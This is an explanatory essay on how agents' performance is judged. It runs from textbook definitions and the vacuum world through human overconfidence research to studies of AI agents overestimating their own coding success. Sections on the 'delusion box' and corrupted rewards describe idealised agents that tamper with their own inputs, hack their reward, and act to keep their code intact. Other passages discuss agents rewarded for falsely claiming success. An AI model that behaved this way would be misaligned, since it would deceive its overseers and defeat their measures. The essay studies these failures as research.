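# Performance measures for agents: who judges success, and why you get what you ask for

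## What is a performance measure, and what does it judge?

In artificial intelligence, a performance measure is the standard by which an observer decides how well an agent has done in its environment. The agent may be a robot, a program or a person, and the measure may be tournament points, the state of a floor or the number of criminals a police force takes off the street. University courses still teach the idea much as Russell and Norvig (1995) presented it in *Intelligent Agents*, the second chapter of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. The chapter attached two claims to the definition, both of which depend on what the measure scores: the standard should come from outside the agent, and "you often get what you ask for".

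### Agents, environments and histories

An agent is anything that perceives an environment and acts on it. The textbook's running example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, A and B, each either clean or dirty. At each step, the cleaner's sensors give it a percept, which tells it which square it is on and whether that square is dirty. It cannot see the other square. The cleaner then takes one action: it moves left, moves right or sucks up dirt.

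The environment could in principle be the whole universe. In practice, according to the fourth edition of *Artificial Intelligence* (2020), it is the part whose state the designer cares about, which affects what the agent perceives and which the agent's actions affect. The cleaner's world has eight possible states, each defined by three facts: where the cleaner is, whether A is dirty, and whether B is dirty.

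An agent function fully describes what an agent does. It is a rule that maps every possible sequence of percepts to an action. A simple rule for the cleaner is to suck if the current square is dirty and otherwise go to the other square. The agent program is the code that carries out the rule, and two quite different programs can carry out the same rule.

Put the cleaner on A with dirt on both squares and let it run. It sucks, moves right, sucks again, and from then on shuttles between two clean squares. The environment passes through a sequence of states, and this sequence is the thing a performance measure scores. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, write the measure as a function

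U : **X**^**T** → ℝ

where **X** is the set of possible environment states, **T** is the set of time steps, **X**^**T** is the set of all histories (one state for each time step), and ℝ is the real numbers. U takes a whole history and returns one number.

A performance measure scores whole histories, not just the final state. Two cleaners may both leave a spotless floor at the end of the day, even though one finished in three steps and the other dawdled until the last minute. A score for the final state alone would be the same for both. The measure also scores states of the environment rather than the agent's opinion of how things went. The third edition of the chapter, also titled *Intelligent Agents*, stresses this because an agent could otherwise earn a perfect score by deluding itself.

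### Expected performance

If the designer knows the environment exactly, and nothing in it happens by chance, an agent function f and an environment E produce exactly one history. Russell and Subramanian call it effects(f, E), and the agent's performance is simply U of that history. Usually the designer knows less. The dirt may lie anywhere, and the cleaner may start on either square. The value of the agent is then an average:

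V(f, **E**) = Σ p(E) · U(effects(f, E))

The sum runs over the bold **E**, the set of environments the agent might meet. E is one environment in that set, p(E) is the probability the designer assigns to it, and effects(f, E) is the history that the agent and that environment produce together. U assigns that history a score, and V is the agent's expected performance. If chance operates inside the environment, as when a wheel slips, the same idea holds, but each possible history is weighted by the probability that the agent and environment produce it.

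The two-square world is small enough to work through. The third edition of *Intelligent Agents* awards one point for each clean square at each time step, over a lifetime of 1,000 steps, and stipulates that clean squares stay clean. In an exercise from aimacode's *Artificial Intelligence AIMA Exercises*, a companion to the textbook, students run the simple cleaner from every starting position and average the scores. Scoring the state after each action gives the figures in the second column below. It makes no difference whether the cleaner starts on A or B, so four cases cover all eight.

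| Dirt at the start | Shuttling cleaner, moves free | Shuttling cleaner, each move costs a point | Cleaner that stops when done, each move costs a point |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,999 |
| On the cleaner's own square | 2,000 | 1,001 | 1,999 |
| On the other square | 1,999 | 1,000 | 1,998 |
| On both | 1,998 | 1,000 | 1,997 |
| Average, all starts equally likely | 1,999.25 | 1,000.25 | 1,998.25 |

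### Rational by which measure?

Russell and Norvig define a rational agent as one that, for every sequence of percepts it might receive, picks the action expected to maximise its performance measure, given those percepts and whatever knowledge its designer built in. Whether an agent is rational therefore depends on the measure, the agent's percepts so far, its knowledge of the environment, and the actions open to it.

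The table shows what happens when only the measure changes. With free moves, the shuttling cleaner averages 1,999.25 points and no agent can do better, because it removes the dirt as fast as the layout allows. It is rational. Charge one point per move and the same cleaner, doing exactly the same things, loses about half its score, while a cleaner that checks the other square once and then stays put loses a single point. Now the shuttling is irrational. Nobody has touched the machine. Asking whether the cleaner is rational, full stop, has no answer, any more than asking whether a runner is winning without saying which race. (The charge for moving is still a charge on environment states, since the cleaner's position is part of the state.)

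The cleaner that stops would also average 1,999.25 under the free-moves measure, so it ties with the one that keeps moving. The measure gives no weight to electricity or noise, so the quiet machine scores no higher, and both count as rational.

Helmert (2024), in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*, a lecture course at the University of Basel, makes the same argument about a more realistic cleaner, one that returns to base when its battery is low and skips any room where the owner is present. In a world where only the agent changes anything, Helmert counts this cleaner as perfectly rational if it earns a point for each dirty room it cleans, but not if it loses a point for each dirty room at each step. His slides give no reason, but a likely one is that the second measure penalizes delay, so a cleaner that skips a dirty room because its owner is there loses a point at every step until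 the room is clean.

Which agent counts as rational also depends on the environment. If clean squares may become dirty again, a cleaner that stops for good after one check is no longer rational, and a rational agent would go back now and then to look. Russell and Subramanian therefore combine the environment and U into a single object, the task environment, which they describe as the problem the designer has to solve.

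### The man and the aircraft door

The word "expected" in the definition of rationality means that an action is judged by what the agent could foresee, not by how it turned out. Russell and Norvig illustrate this with a man walking along the Champs Elysées who sees an old friend across the street. There is no traffic and he has nothing else to do, so he starts across. A cargo door then falls off an airliner passing at 33,000 feet and crushes him. The outcome was terrible, but crossing was rational because, given what he could perceive and know, it would almost always have gone well. Only an omniscient agent would know the actual outcome of its actions in advance, and no designer can build one, so no agent could meet a specification that required the action that turns out best.

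They add that giving the man a door-detecting radar or a protective steel cage would improve his results without making him any more rational. A performance measure can therefore rank one agent above another because of its equipment, even when neither has chosen badly. Similarly, the clock in their chapter shows the wrong time after its owner flies from California to Australia, but the owner has no reason to fault it because it cannot perceive the journey.

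A rational agent is still responsible for ignorance it could have avoided, because gathering information is one of the actions it is judged on. Someone who crosses a busy road without looking has not perceived the oncoming lorry, but the risk of crossing without looking is too great, and looking first raises the expected score.

In their historical discussion, Russell and Subramanian say that the expectation in perfect rationality follows the agent's own beliefs, whereas the probabilities p(E) in the formula for V are the designer's. If the agent's beliefs match those probabilities, an agent that chooses rationally given its beliefs also has the highest V. If the designer has built in a false belief, such as that square B is always clean, the cleaner may choose perfectly given that belief and still leave half the floor dirty. The low score alone does not show whether the fault lies in the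 agent's beliefs or in how it chooses.

The time an agent spends thinking also affects its performance. In tournament chess, a program that searched every line to the end of the game would run out of time and lose long before it found the best move. Russell and Subramanian conclude that perfect rationality is out of reach in any non-trivial environment, because computing the best action takes time and the environment changes in the meantime. They propose looking for the program with the highest V among those the machine can run, which they call bounded-optimal. U already accounts for thinking time, because a loss on the clock is part of the history however good the program's next moves would have been.

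### The measure and what is inside the agent

An observer outside the agent applies a performance measure to what happened. The measure is easily confused with several things inside the agent. A goal describes the situations the agent is to reach, such as being at the passenger's destination. A utility function is finer-grained and gives each state a number, so that the agent can trade speed against safety. A reward is a signal that the agent receives while it runs, indicating that something good or bad has happened.

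Writers use "utility" for both internal and external measures. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, an essay on the field's foundations, credits Daniel Bernoulli in 1738 with moving the notion of value from an external quantity, typically money, to an internal one that he called utility. Russell and Subramanian nevertheless call their U a utility function, while insisting that it is external to the agent and that an agent need not represent it. The third edition of *Intelligent Agents* distinguishes the two terms, calling the utility function an "internalization" of the performance measure. If the two agree, an agent that maximises its own utility will be rational by the external measure, but the definition does not guarantee that they agree.

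An agent can also do well without such a copy. Russell and Norvig's example is the square-root key on a calculator. The percept is a number x, and the right action is to display a positive z whose square equals x to about 15 decimal places. The program starts from a guess of 1 and repeatedly replaces z by z − (z² − x)/(2z), which is Newton's method. For x = 2 it goes to 1.5, then 1.41667, then 1.41422, and soon reaches the required accuracy. The program contains no notion of success or of a user who wants the answer, although it does stop when z² is close enough to x, a test that looks much like the standard itself. A long table of roots would put the same digits on the display without any test, and it would get the same score because the observer judges only what appears. The two-square cleaner, which has a rule for dirt and a rule for no dirt, is perhaps a clearer example.

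*The Vacuum World*, course code for a larger version of the cleaning problem, shows this separation by making the scoring function part of the environment. The function gives 100 points for each piece of dirt the cleaner has picked up, takes off one point per step, and takes off 1,000 if the cleaner fails to return home.

Colton (2004), in the lecture notes *Artificial Intelligence Agents*, says that an agent should be evaluated independently of any measure it uses internally. He describes RHINO, a robot museum guide that had to travel safely between exhibits and inform visitors about them. RHINO planned its route using its distance from the chosen exhibit as a utility function, but that distance could fall to zero without visitors learning anything about the exhibit. Colton reports results that can be observed from outside: RHINO operated for 47 hours, travelled 18.6 kilometres and had one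 harmless collision.

Rewards are the subtlest case because they come from outside the agent but become part of what it perceives. The textbook's learning agent has a critic that compares percepts with a fixed performance standard and passes on feedback. A chess program may perceive that it has checkmated its opponent, but it needs the standard to tell it that checkmate is good. For an automated taxi, the standard might mark tips as reward and their absence as penalty, so that the taxi can learn not to throw its passengers about. A polite passenger may tip even after a dreadful ride, so a reward doesn't guarantee that the taxi drove well. In the textbook's scheme, the standard must stay fixed and conceptually outside the agent, because the agent must not adjust it to suit its own behaviour.

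The fourth edition of *Artificial Intelligence* places a machine's performance measure initially in the mind of the designer or the users. People, by contrast, have preferences of their own, and the book judges their rationality by outcomes desirable from their point of view. The designer may write a version of the measure into the machine or leave it implicit. The fourth edition also allows for agents that start out uncertain about the true measure and learn more about it from what people do, though their estimate can be wrong. For example, a taxi that constantly sounds its horn to warn pedestrians might learn from seeing people cover their ears.

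### Two senses of "subjective"

Russell and Norvig's 1995 chapter contrasts asking the agent for a "subjective opinion" of its own performance with using an "objective performance measure imposed by some authority". In the chapter, "subjective" and "objective" describe who judges, the agent or somebody else. In ordinary speech, they more often distinguish a verdict based on someone's opinion from one based on a fixed test that anybody could apply with the same result.

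The two distinctions are independent. A householder who looks at the floor and gives it seven out of ten is an outside judge, so the verdict is objective in the textbook's sense, even though it is an opinion. A cleaner that weighs the dirt in its own bag and transmits the figure is reporting on itself, even though the figure comes from a scale. "Self-report" is a clearer name for an agent's own statement of how well it did, and "judgement-based measure" is a clearer name for an outside measure that rests on the opinion of a person or a model.

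Opinion can also enter earlier, when someone chooses the standard. Colton asks whether the police acted rationally in convicting Al Capone of tax evasion. If the standard is convicting people of the crimes they committed, the police failed, because Capone was never convicted of the murders. They succeeded if the standard is getting criminals off the street, and with the evidence they had, the tax charge was their only way to do it. Both standards come from outside the police, and court records would show whether the police met them. Colton concedes that people will disagree about which standard to apply.

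## Why not ask the agent how well it did?

The agent was there for the whole run, so asking it how well it did would be easier than relying on an outside observer, who may have to build a test, hire a judge or wait months for the result. Russell and Norvig briefly consider the idea and reject it, but their reason changed between editions of the textbook, and the two reasons rule out different things.

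### Two versions of the argument

The 1995 chapter *Intelligent Agents* raises two difficulties with asking the agent. Some agents could not answer, such as the two-square cleaner, which has no means of forming an opinion. Others would delude themselves, and people in particular are notorious for "sour grapes", deciding after a failure that they never really wanted the thing. The chapter therefore proposes that an outside authority set the standard.

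Sour grapes is a slightly odd example of delusion. A job applicant who gets a rejection letter and then says the job looked dull has the facts right but has changed the standard for success. So a self-report can go wrong in what the agent believes happened or in what it counts as success. An outside authority can keep the standard fixed, but that alone doesn't correct the agent's beliefs about the facts.

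The third edition of *Intelligent Agents* keeps the sour grapes example, now about a Nobel Prize, but first gives a different argument, that an agent judged by its own opinion could be perfectly rational just by deluding itself. This doesn't depend on how common delusion is. When the measure is the agent's opinion, the agent can raise its score by changing that opinion, and this is usually the easiest way. A cleaner that could set an internal "floor clean" flag would be right, by that measure, to set it and stop, because the measure doesn't include the actual state of the floor.

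The third edition's argument is stronger than the 1995 one. The 1995 argument depends on how agents happen to be, so an observer could still trust the word of a clear-headed, articulate agent. The third edition's argument applies even to that agent, because judging it by its own opinion gives it a reason to stop being clear-headed. But the argument only applies to agents that can change their opinion without changing the floor, which a cleaner with two fixed rules cannot do.

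This argument shows only that an agent's opinion cannot *be* the measure. The opinion might still be good evidence about a measure that someone else has fixed, just as a patient's account is evidence about an illness. Whether to use self-reports as evidence depends on how often they are wrong, and why. The weaker 1995 argument addresses that question and can be tested with data.

### Four causes of a false report

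An agent may give a false report because it cannot observe the outcome. Once the cleaner has left square A, it cannot tell whether someone has dropped crumbs there. An agent may also observe the outcome but make an honest mistake, as when dust on the sensor looks like dust on the floor. A person may keep a false belief because it is pleasant. And an agent may know that it failed but claim success because it is rewarded for the claim. A contractor has this incentive if the client pays on the contractor's word that the job is finished, and an AI system would have it if its trainers rewarded it for reporting success.

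The causes call for different remedies. A better sensor helps the cleaner but does nothing about the contractor. Paying for accuracy may deter lying, and perhaps self-flattery, but it cannot supply information the agent never had. In practice the causes mix, and they look alike from the outside because in each case the agent reports that the job went well when it did not. Experiments on people can separate some of them.

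### People estimating their own scores

"Overconfidence" can mean at least three different errors, which Moore and Healy separated in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008). Overestimation is thinking one did better than one did. Overplacement is exaggerating how well one did compared with other people. Overprecision is being too sure of one's estimate, whether it is high or low. A student can make one of these errors without the others, and can even overestimate their own score while wrongly believing that everyone else did better.

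Moore and Healy gave 82 students 18 ten-question trivia quizzes, of which six were easy, six medium and six hard. After each quiz, before seeing the answers, the students estimated their own score and that of a randomly chosen earlier participant. The overplacement column below shows the students' estimated lead over that participant minus their actual lead.

| Quiz | Average score | Average estimate of own score | Overestimation | Overplacement |
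|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | −0.22 | 0.48 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | 0.79 | −1.36 |

On hard quizzes the students overestimated their scores and yet thought too poorly of themselves beside others. On easy quizzes both errors changed sign. Vanity would not produce this pattern, at least not by itself. Moore and Healy explain it with a model in which a student combines what she expected beforehand with an imperfect impression of how the quiz went:

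estimate = w · prior expectation + (1 − w) · impression

The weight w lies between 0 and 1. It is 0 if the impression has no error and grows as the impression gets noisier. Before a quiz, students expected to score 5.36 on average. After a hard quiz, their average estimate was 1.50 and their true average was 0.71, which fits a w of about 0.17. For easy quizzes, w comes out at about 0.06. Moore and Healy think the likely reason is that people have better information on easy questions. People can tell whether they know the capital of the United States, but are less sure whether they have named the best-selling album of all time. They have even worse information about other people, so their estimates of other people's scores stay even closer to what they expected beforehand, which explains the last column.

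This error is honest, and a sensible person with a noisy impression should make it. An observer cannot correct self-reports by subtracting a fixed amount, because reports on easy tasks need to be adjusted upward. The students learned their true scores after every round, but their estimates did not steadily improve over the 18 rounds.

Overprecision behaved differently, in that students were too sure of their estimates at every level of difficulty. For each estimate, Moore and Healy worked out the range of scores that the student was about 90% sure contained the true one. Across all estimates of their own and other people's scores, the range contained the true score 73.1% of the time. For estimates made after the quiz, the figure was 85.6%. Moore and Healy concede that their theory does little to explain overprecision.

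Those are averages over everyone who took a quiz. Ehrlinger, Johnson and colleagues (2008), in *Why the unskilled are unaware*, looked at who makes the largest errors. They asked 124 psychology students to estimate their marks immediately after a 40-point exam. On average, the bottom quarter estimated 30.4 but scored 22.2, and they put themselves at the 61st percentile of the class when they were at the 15th. The top quarter estimated 32.9 and scored 34.8. Kruger and Dunning had proposed an explanation for such results in 1999: someone who does not know the rules of grammar, for example, makes mistakes and cannot spot them for the same reason.

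Krueger and Mueller objected in 2002 that statistics could produce much of this pattern. An exam measures knowledge imperfectly, so the bottom quarter includes students who had a bad day, and the link between estimates and marks looks weaker than it is. If people also generally rate themselves above average, the weakest students will look wildly overconfident and the strongest roughly right or modest, even if everyone is equally bad at judging themselves. Burson, Larrick and Klayman (2006) raised a different objection, about comparisons with peers. People tend to think they did better than others when a task feels easy and worse when it feels hard, so the best performers are accurate on easy tasks and the weakest are accurate on hard ones.

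To answer the first objection, Ehrlinger and colleagues used a second exam, five weeks later, to estimate how reliable the marks were. The two sets of marks correlated at 0.50. They applied the standard correction, dividing the slope that relates estimates to marks by the reliability, which reduced the bottom quarter's overestimate from 8.4 points to 7.2. They also studied a college debating tournament where nobody learned any results until six preliminary rounds were over. Debaters in the bottom quarter believed they had won 59% of their debates but had won 22%. The researchers could apply the reliability correction only to the judges' scores, where it reduced the overestimate from 2.0 points to 1.9. As for difficulty, the exam was hard by ordinary standards, and the bottom quarter had failed it.

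The correction removes noise in the exam but not the noise in what students know about their own work, which is the kind that Moore and Healy's model relies on. It therefore does not settle whether weak performers are especially bad at judging themselves or whether everyone's self-knowledge is equally imprecise. For anybody deciding whether to rely on self-reports, that dispute matters less than how little the estimates varied with the scores. The top quarter scored 12.6 points higher than the bottom quarter, but their estimates were only 2.5 points higher, so an examiner with only the estimates would have had a hard time telling the best students from the worst.

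Ehrlinger and colleagues also tested whether people know how well they did but prefer not to say. After 57 undergraduates took a 20-question logic test, the researchers offered some of them $100 for naming their exact number of correct answers and a smaller prize for coming close. The offer made no detectable difference, and nobody won the $100. At a shooting competition, the researchers offered some gun owners $10 if their confidence on a firearms safety test matched their accuracy. That did not help either, and the lowest scorers among them became, if anything, more overconfident.

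With samples of 57 and 46, a modest effect could have gone unnoticed. Still, the result is some evidence against the view that people privately know their score and exaggerate it to the experimenter. It is weaker evidence about motivated belief, because a sincere but flattering opinion would persist despite the offer of money, just as an honest mistake would.

### Developers and the clock

The students at least saw every question, but a self-report sometimes concerns something that nobody saw. The best-known recent case comes from a trial of AI tools for programmers, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 experienced developers, who completed 246 real tasks in large software projects to which they had contributed for five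 years on average. The developers forecast how long each task would take with and without AI tools, and a simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use them. When the tools were allowed, most developers used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in language model.

Becker and colleagues define the effect as

S = (expected time with AI allowed ÷ expected time with AI disallowed) − 1

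and estimate it with an adjustment for how hard each task looked beforehand. The developers forecast that the tools would cut their time by 24%. When the study was over, they estimated that the tools had cut it by 20%. In fact the tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The 95% interval is wide, from 2% to 39% longer, but nowhere near the developers' estimate.

Outsiders also got this wrong. Economists forecast a 39% saving and machine-learning researchers 38%, and both forecasts were less accurate than those of the developers doing the work. The developers' error was corrected by measuring the actual result.

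I think the developers misjudged the speed-up mainly because they couldn't observe it, rather than out of vanity. The speed-up is a comparison between doing a task with AI and doing it without, and each developer did each task only once. They were decent judges of time in general, and their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without. Over-optimism about the tools may also have contributed to the error, and Becker and colleagues list it among the likely causes of the slowdown itself.

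The developers themselves logged how long they spent on each task. Most also recorded their screens, and for the detailed analysis of those recordings the researchers discarded any whose length differed from the logged time by more than 20%. So the trial's measurements also relied on self-report. The developers could report how long a task took well enough to be useful, but they could not tell how much the tools had changed that time. The researchers used random assignment to estimate the change.

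The speed effect has probably changed since then. In a second experiment, reported in February by METR (2026), 57 developers worked on more than 800 tasks under similar rules. With AI, tasks took 18% less time among the ten developers who returned from the first trial (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less among the 47 new ones (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero. METR calls the data an unreliable signal and suspects that they understate the benefit, because some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. The report doesn't include a new comparison of believed and measured speed effects, so the gap of about 40 points in the 2025 trial remains a result about one group and one generation of tools.

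Claims have grown since then. In a survey published that May, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about their gains from AI, and the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast. Their median estimates of the gain in *value* were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. METR had no measured times to compare with these answers. It looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect public work by two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. They may have corrected their estimates or overcorrected them, and METR leans weakly towards the first explanation.

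### Agents that choose what they see

An agent might tamper with the evidence before judging its results, which people who misjudge their own results rarely do. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) asked what an ideal agent would do if it could tamper in this way. They modelled their agents on AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that weighs up every computable environment it might be in, and gave them a "delusion box", which lets an agent rewrite its inputs before it receives them. The vacuum cleaner would have a simple version of this box if it could tape a picture of a clean floor over its own camera.

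Whether an agent uses the box depends on what it maximises. A reinforcement-learning agent maximises a reward signal that arrives among its inputs. As LessWrong's *Delusion box* explains, its utility depends on nothing else in the world, so it uses the box to replace its inputs with whatever indicates the maximum reward. A goal-seeking agent in this framework succeeds when its observations match a target, so it uses the box to produce matching observations. A prediction-seeking agent succeeds by forecasting its next observation, so it uses the box to make that observation very easy to forecast. A knowledge-seeking agent doesn't use the box, because it values new information about its environment and gets none from inputs it writes itself.

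The three agents that use the box maximise a function of their observations, whereas Russell and Subramanian's U is a function of environment states. The box breaks the link between observations and states. None of these agents needs to be deluded in the human sense. Such a cleaner could predict perfectly that the floor will stay dirty and would still tape up the picture, because the state of the floor is not an input to the function it maximises. The third edition's argument about the agent's opinion also applies to its inputs.

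Ring and Orseau also let the environment read and alter the agent's code. Under reasonable assumptions, the reinforcement-learning agent then acts as if its only task were to survive, in the sense of keeping its code intact. Its reward is already at the maximum, so only a change to its code could lower it. These results apply to ideal agents that understand what the box does. An ordinary learning program might never discover it.

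One response is to compute utility from the agent's model of the world rather than from its raw inputs. *Wireheading* means stimulating one's own reward directly, and *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* presents model-based utility as the natural way to avoid it. A cleaner built like this would predict that the taped-up picture leaves the floor dirty, and would see no gain in it. The model has to be accurate, but the essay answers that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems. For example, a man who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while drying his hair. That is fair, but an agent with no incentive to deceive itself can still make honest mistakes.

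A broken sensor can put an agent in the same position without any box. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) study agents whose observed reward may differ from the true reward. For example, a faulty sensor might show the maximum reward in a state that is really worth very little, and the agent will come to prefer that state. They find that ordinary reinforcement learning does badly here, even under strong simplifying assumptions and even when the agent tries to allow for corruption. In the simplest case, the agent has only the high reading to go on, so it can't tell whether the state is valuable or the sensor is faulty.

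They examine two ways around this. Richer data can sometimes overcome systematic sensor errors completely, for example when the agent also learns from what people do and so has evidence that doesn't depend on the faulty sensor. The other way is to have the agent pick at random among the high readings instead of always taking the highest. Suppose a hundred rooms send readings. Nine are correctly read as worth 90 points each, and a tenth is worth nothing but reads 100 because its sensor is broken. Every other room reads lower. An agent that always picks the highest reading gets nothing, while one that picks at random among the top ten averages 81 points. Randomising helps only if bad readings are rare among the high ones, and Everitt and colleagues claim only partial protection under some assumptions.

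### Making an honest report pay

The best argument for self-report is that the agent may know things no observer saw. In METR's second experiment, between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. METR could not have learned this from the logged times, because those tasks were never logged. The self-reports showed that its outside measure was biased, and in which direction. Moore and Healy's students also had useful private knowledge. The wider the range of scores a student allowed for, the further off the student's estimate tended to be.

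An observer who wants such knowledge can ask for a probability and charge for inaccuracy. Suppose an agent has a 0.4 chance of having succeeded, and knows it. It reports a probability q. Somebody then checks the outcome, counts success as 1 and failure as 0, and charges the square of the difference between the outcome and q. The agent's expected loss is

0.4(1 − q)² + 0.6q² = 0.24 + (q − 0.4)²

The 0.24 comes from uncertainty about the outcome, and no report can reduce it. The other term is the extra loss the agent expects from misreporting. If the agent reports its actual belief, 0.4, it expects to lose 0.24, and if it reports 0.9, it expects to lose 0.49. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if the agent does best by reporting what it believes, as it does here.

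Small changes to the scoring rule can remove the incentive to report honestly. If the observer penalizes the absolute difference instead of its square, the expected loss is 0.4 + 0.2q, and the agent's best report is that it certainly failed. Becker and colleagues paid their outside forecasters by a squared-error rule with a floor at zero, so that nobody could owe money, and they acknowledge that the floor makes the rule improper. A forecaster who sees a small chance of an extreme result can ignore it, because once an error is large enough to reduce the payment to zero, a larger error can't reduce it further.

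A proper scoring rule takes away a reason to lie, but it doesn't correct sincere overconfidence. Moore and Healy paid their students by a quadratic rule of this family and told them that honest best guesses would earn the most. Even so, the ranges that should have contained the true score 90% of the time contained it only 73.1% of the time.

Scoring an agent's forecast can even give it a reason to fail. An agent that fails on purpose and reports a probability of zero loses nothing, while the honest agent above expects to lose 0.24. Moore and Healy recognized that a student could answer every question wrongly, predict a score of zero and collect the full $4 for two forecasts. To discourage this, they paid up to $25 for doing well on the quiz itself. On 492 easy quizzes they found only 11 scores of 0 or 1, and only three of those followed a prediction that low.

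This works only if someone other than the agent establishes the outcome. If the agent supplies the outcome too, it can report 1, declare success and lose nothing. The observer doesn't have to check every run. If she checks one in ten, and the agent can't predict or influence which ones, the expected losses fall to 0.024 and 0.049, and the agent still expects to lose less by reporting honestly.

Checking only a few runs becomes dangerous when the agent is rewarded for the claim itself. Suppose the agent receives a bonus of b times q for reporting a chance of success q, and the observer checks a fraction v of the runs. If the agent's true chance of success is p, its best report is p + b/(2v), up to a maximum of 1. With p at 0.4 and b at 0.1, the agent reports 0.45 if the observer checks every run and 0.9 if she checks one in ten.

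Scoring rules cannot check some private knowledge. A developer may correctly say that AI saved an hour on a task, but nobody can see the same developer do that task for the first time without AI. The coin flips let Becker and colleagues check the developers' average claim, but not the claim about any single task.

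## How accurately do today's AI agents report their own success?

A coding agent's prediction of its own success is easier to check than a developer's belief that AI saved an hour. A researcher can ask the agent how likely it is to succeed, let it write the code, and run the code against tests the agent never saw. If forecasting might affect the work, she can have one copy of the model make the forecast and another write the code. Studies from 2025 and 2026 did this and found that almost every model greatly overestimated how often it would succeed. Several could barely tell their good work from their bad, though a few gave reports that an observer could use.

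### Level and order

An agent's confidence estimates can be wrong in their overall level or in how they rank tasks. Suppose an agent passes 30 tasks out of 100. If it gives 80% to every task it passes and 70% to every task it fails, its estimates are far too high overall, but a cutoff between the two values separates the passes from the failures perfectly. If it gives 30% to all 100 tasks, the overall level is exactly right, but the estimates can't distinguish passes from failures. The usual measure of ranking is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen pass has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

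Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 Python tasks, and separately had them attempt the tasks. Every model overestimated its chances of success, but most were better than chance at ranking the tasks by how likely they were to solve them. Newer and larger models generally did no better, except in the Claude family, where overconfidence seemed to fall and ranking seemed to improve as the models became more capable.

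The researchers turned off hidden reasoning for these forecasts, because a model that reasons privately before answering can solve a short task first and then "predict" that it will solve it. Some of the models may forecast their success more accurately when they can reason first.

### Betting on the forecast

In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine contracts in a row. A model that accepted a contract earned $1 for solving the task and lost $1 for failing, and it could see how its earlier contracts had turned out. The researchers picked the tasks so that the model had an even chance of being able to solve each one. A model that accepts every contract, or accepts at random, therefore breaks even on average. A model that knew exactly which tasks it could solve would average 50 cents per contract offered.

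GPT-4.1 hardly changed its predictions as it failed more tasks, and its profit stayed near zero. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of those offered, and its profits rose, even though it got no better at ranking the tasks by how likely it was to succeed and its stated confidence fell only a little. Declining contracts at random would have earned it nothing. So Sonnet must have had some idea from the start which tasks it would fail, but it accepted too many of them until experience made it more cautious.

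No model fully corrected its overconfidence. All of them still predicted success more than half the time after receiving evidence that they had failed half the time.

The contracts also help to separate honest error from misreporting. A contractor who boasts to clients but privately doubts his work would not bet his own money as if the boast were true. The models' decisions, however, were roughly what a rational agent would choose given the probabilities they stated. Barkan and colleagues take this as evidence that models report their confidence reliably, and the errors do look mostly honest. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the researchers asked for both an estimate and a decision on every contract, and a model may have just kept the two consistent.

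### Before, during and after

Longer tasks give an agent more chances to notice that things are going wrong. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of substantial changes to existing software, where the average solution touches 107 lines in about four files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the patches, and automated tests determined which ones worked. A second copy of the same model then reviewed each patch and estimated the probability that it worked. The reviewer could read the code but could not change it or see the test results.

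Before the work began, the reviewer had only the task and the existing code. It had the steps so far during the work and the finished patch afterwards. In the table, each percentage is the reviewer's average estimate, with the AUROC in brackets.

| Moment and question | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: will this succeed? | 70% (0.62) | 99% (0.53) | 64% (0.64) |
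| A quarter of the way through | 67% (0.53) | 87% (0.49) | 58% (0.62) |
| Halfway | 63% (0.51) | 80% (0.64) | 37% (0.52) |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47% (0.53) | 67% (0.64) | 17% (0.52) |
| After: is the patch correct? | 73% (0.58) | 77% (0.51) | 61% (0.55) |
| After: find the bugs first | 61% (0.55) | 62% (0.57) | 47% (0.64) |
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |

Agents' average estimates of their own success are far too high in almost every setting. Kaddour and colleagues describe all their results as showing overconfidence, but their figures include one exception. Three quarters of the way through its tasks, Claude put its chance of success at 17% on average, below its true success rate of 27%.

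During the work, confidence fell in 71% of GPT's runs and 97% of Claude's. These drops were little help in spotting failures, because average confidence never differed by more than five points between successful and failed runs. An engineer who stopped every run in which confidence fell would have stopped successful runs too.

Seeing the finished patch didn't help much either. For all three models, the forecast made beforehand separated successes from failures slightly better than the ordinary review afterwards, despite being based on less information. With only 22 to 35 successes per model, this could be chance. The 95% interval for GPT's AUROC runs from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it. But one case from the study shows how seeing the patch might make an estimate worse. The task was to add a dark-mode setting to qutebrowser, a web browser. Beforehand, the reviewer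 gave a 45% chance of success and identified the main risk, that the agent would have to know the exact name of an internal setting without a reference. After seeing a tidy-looking patch, the reviewer raised the estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

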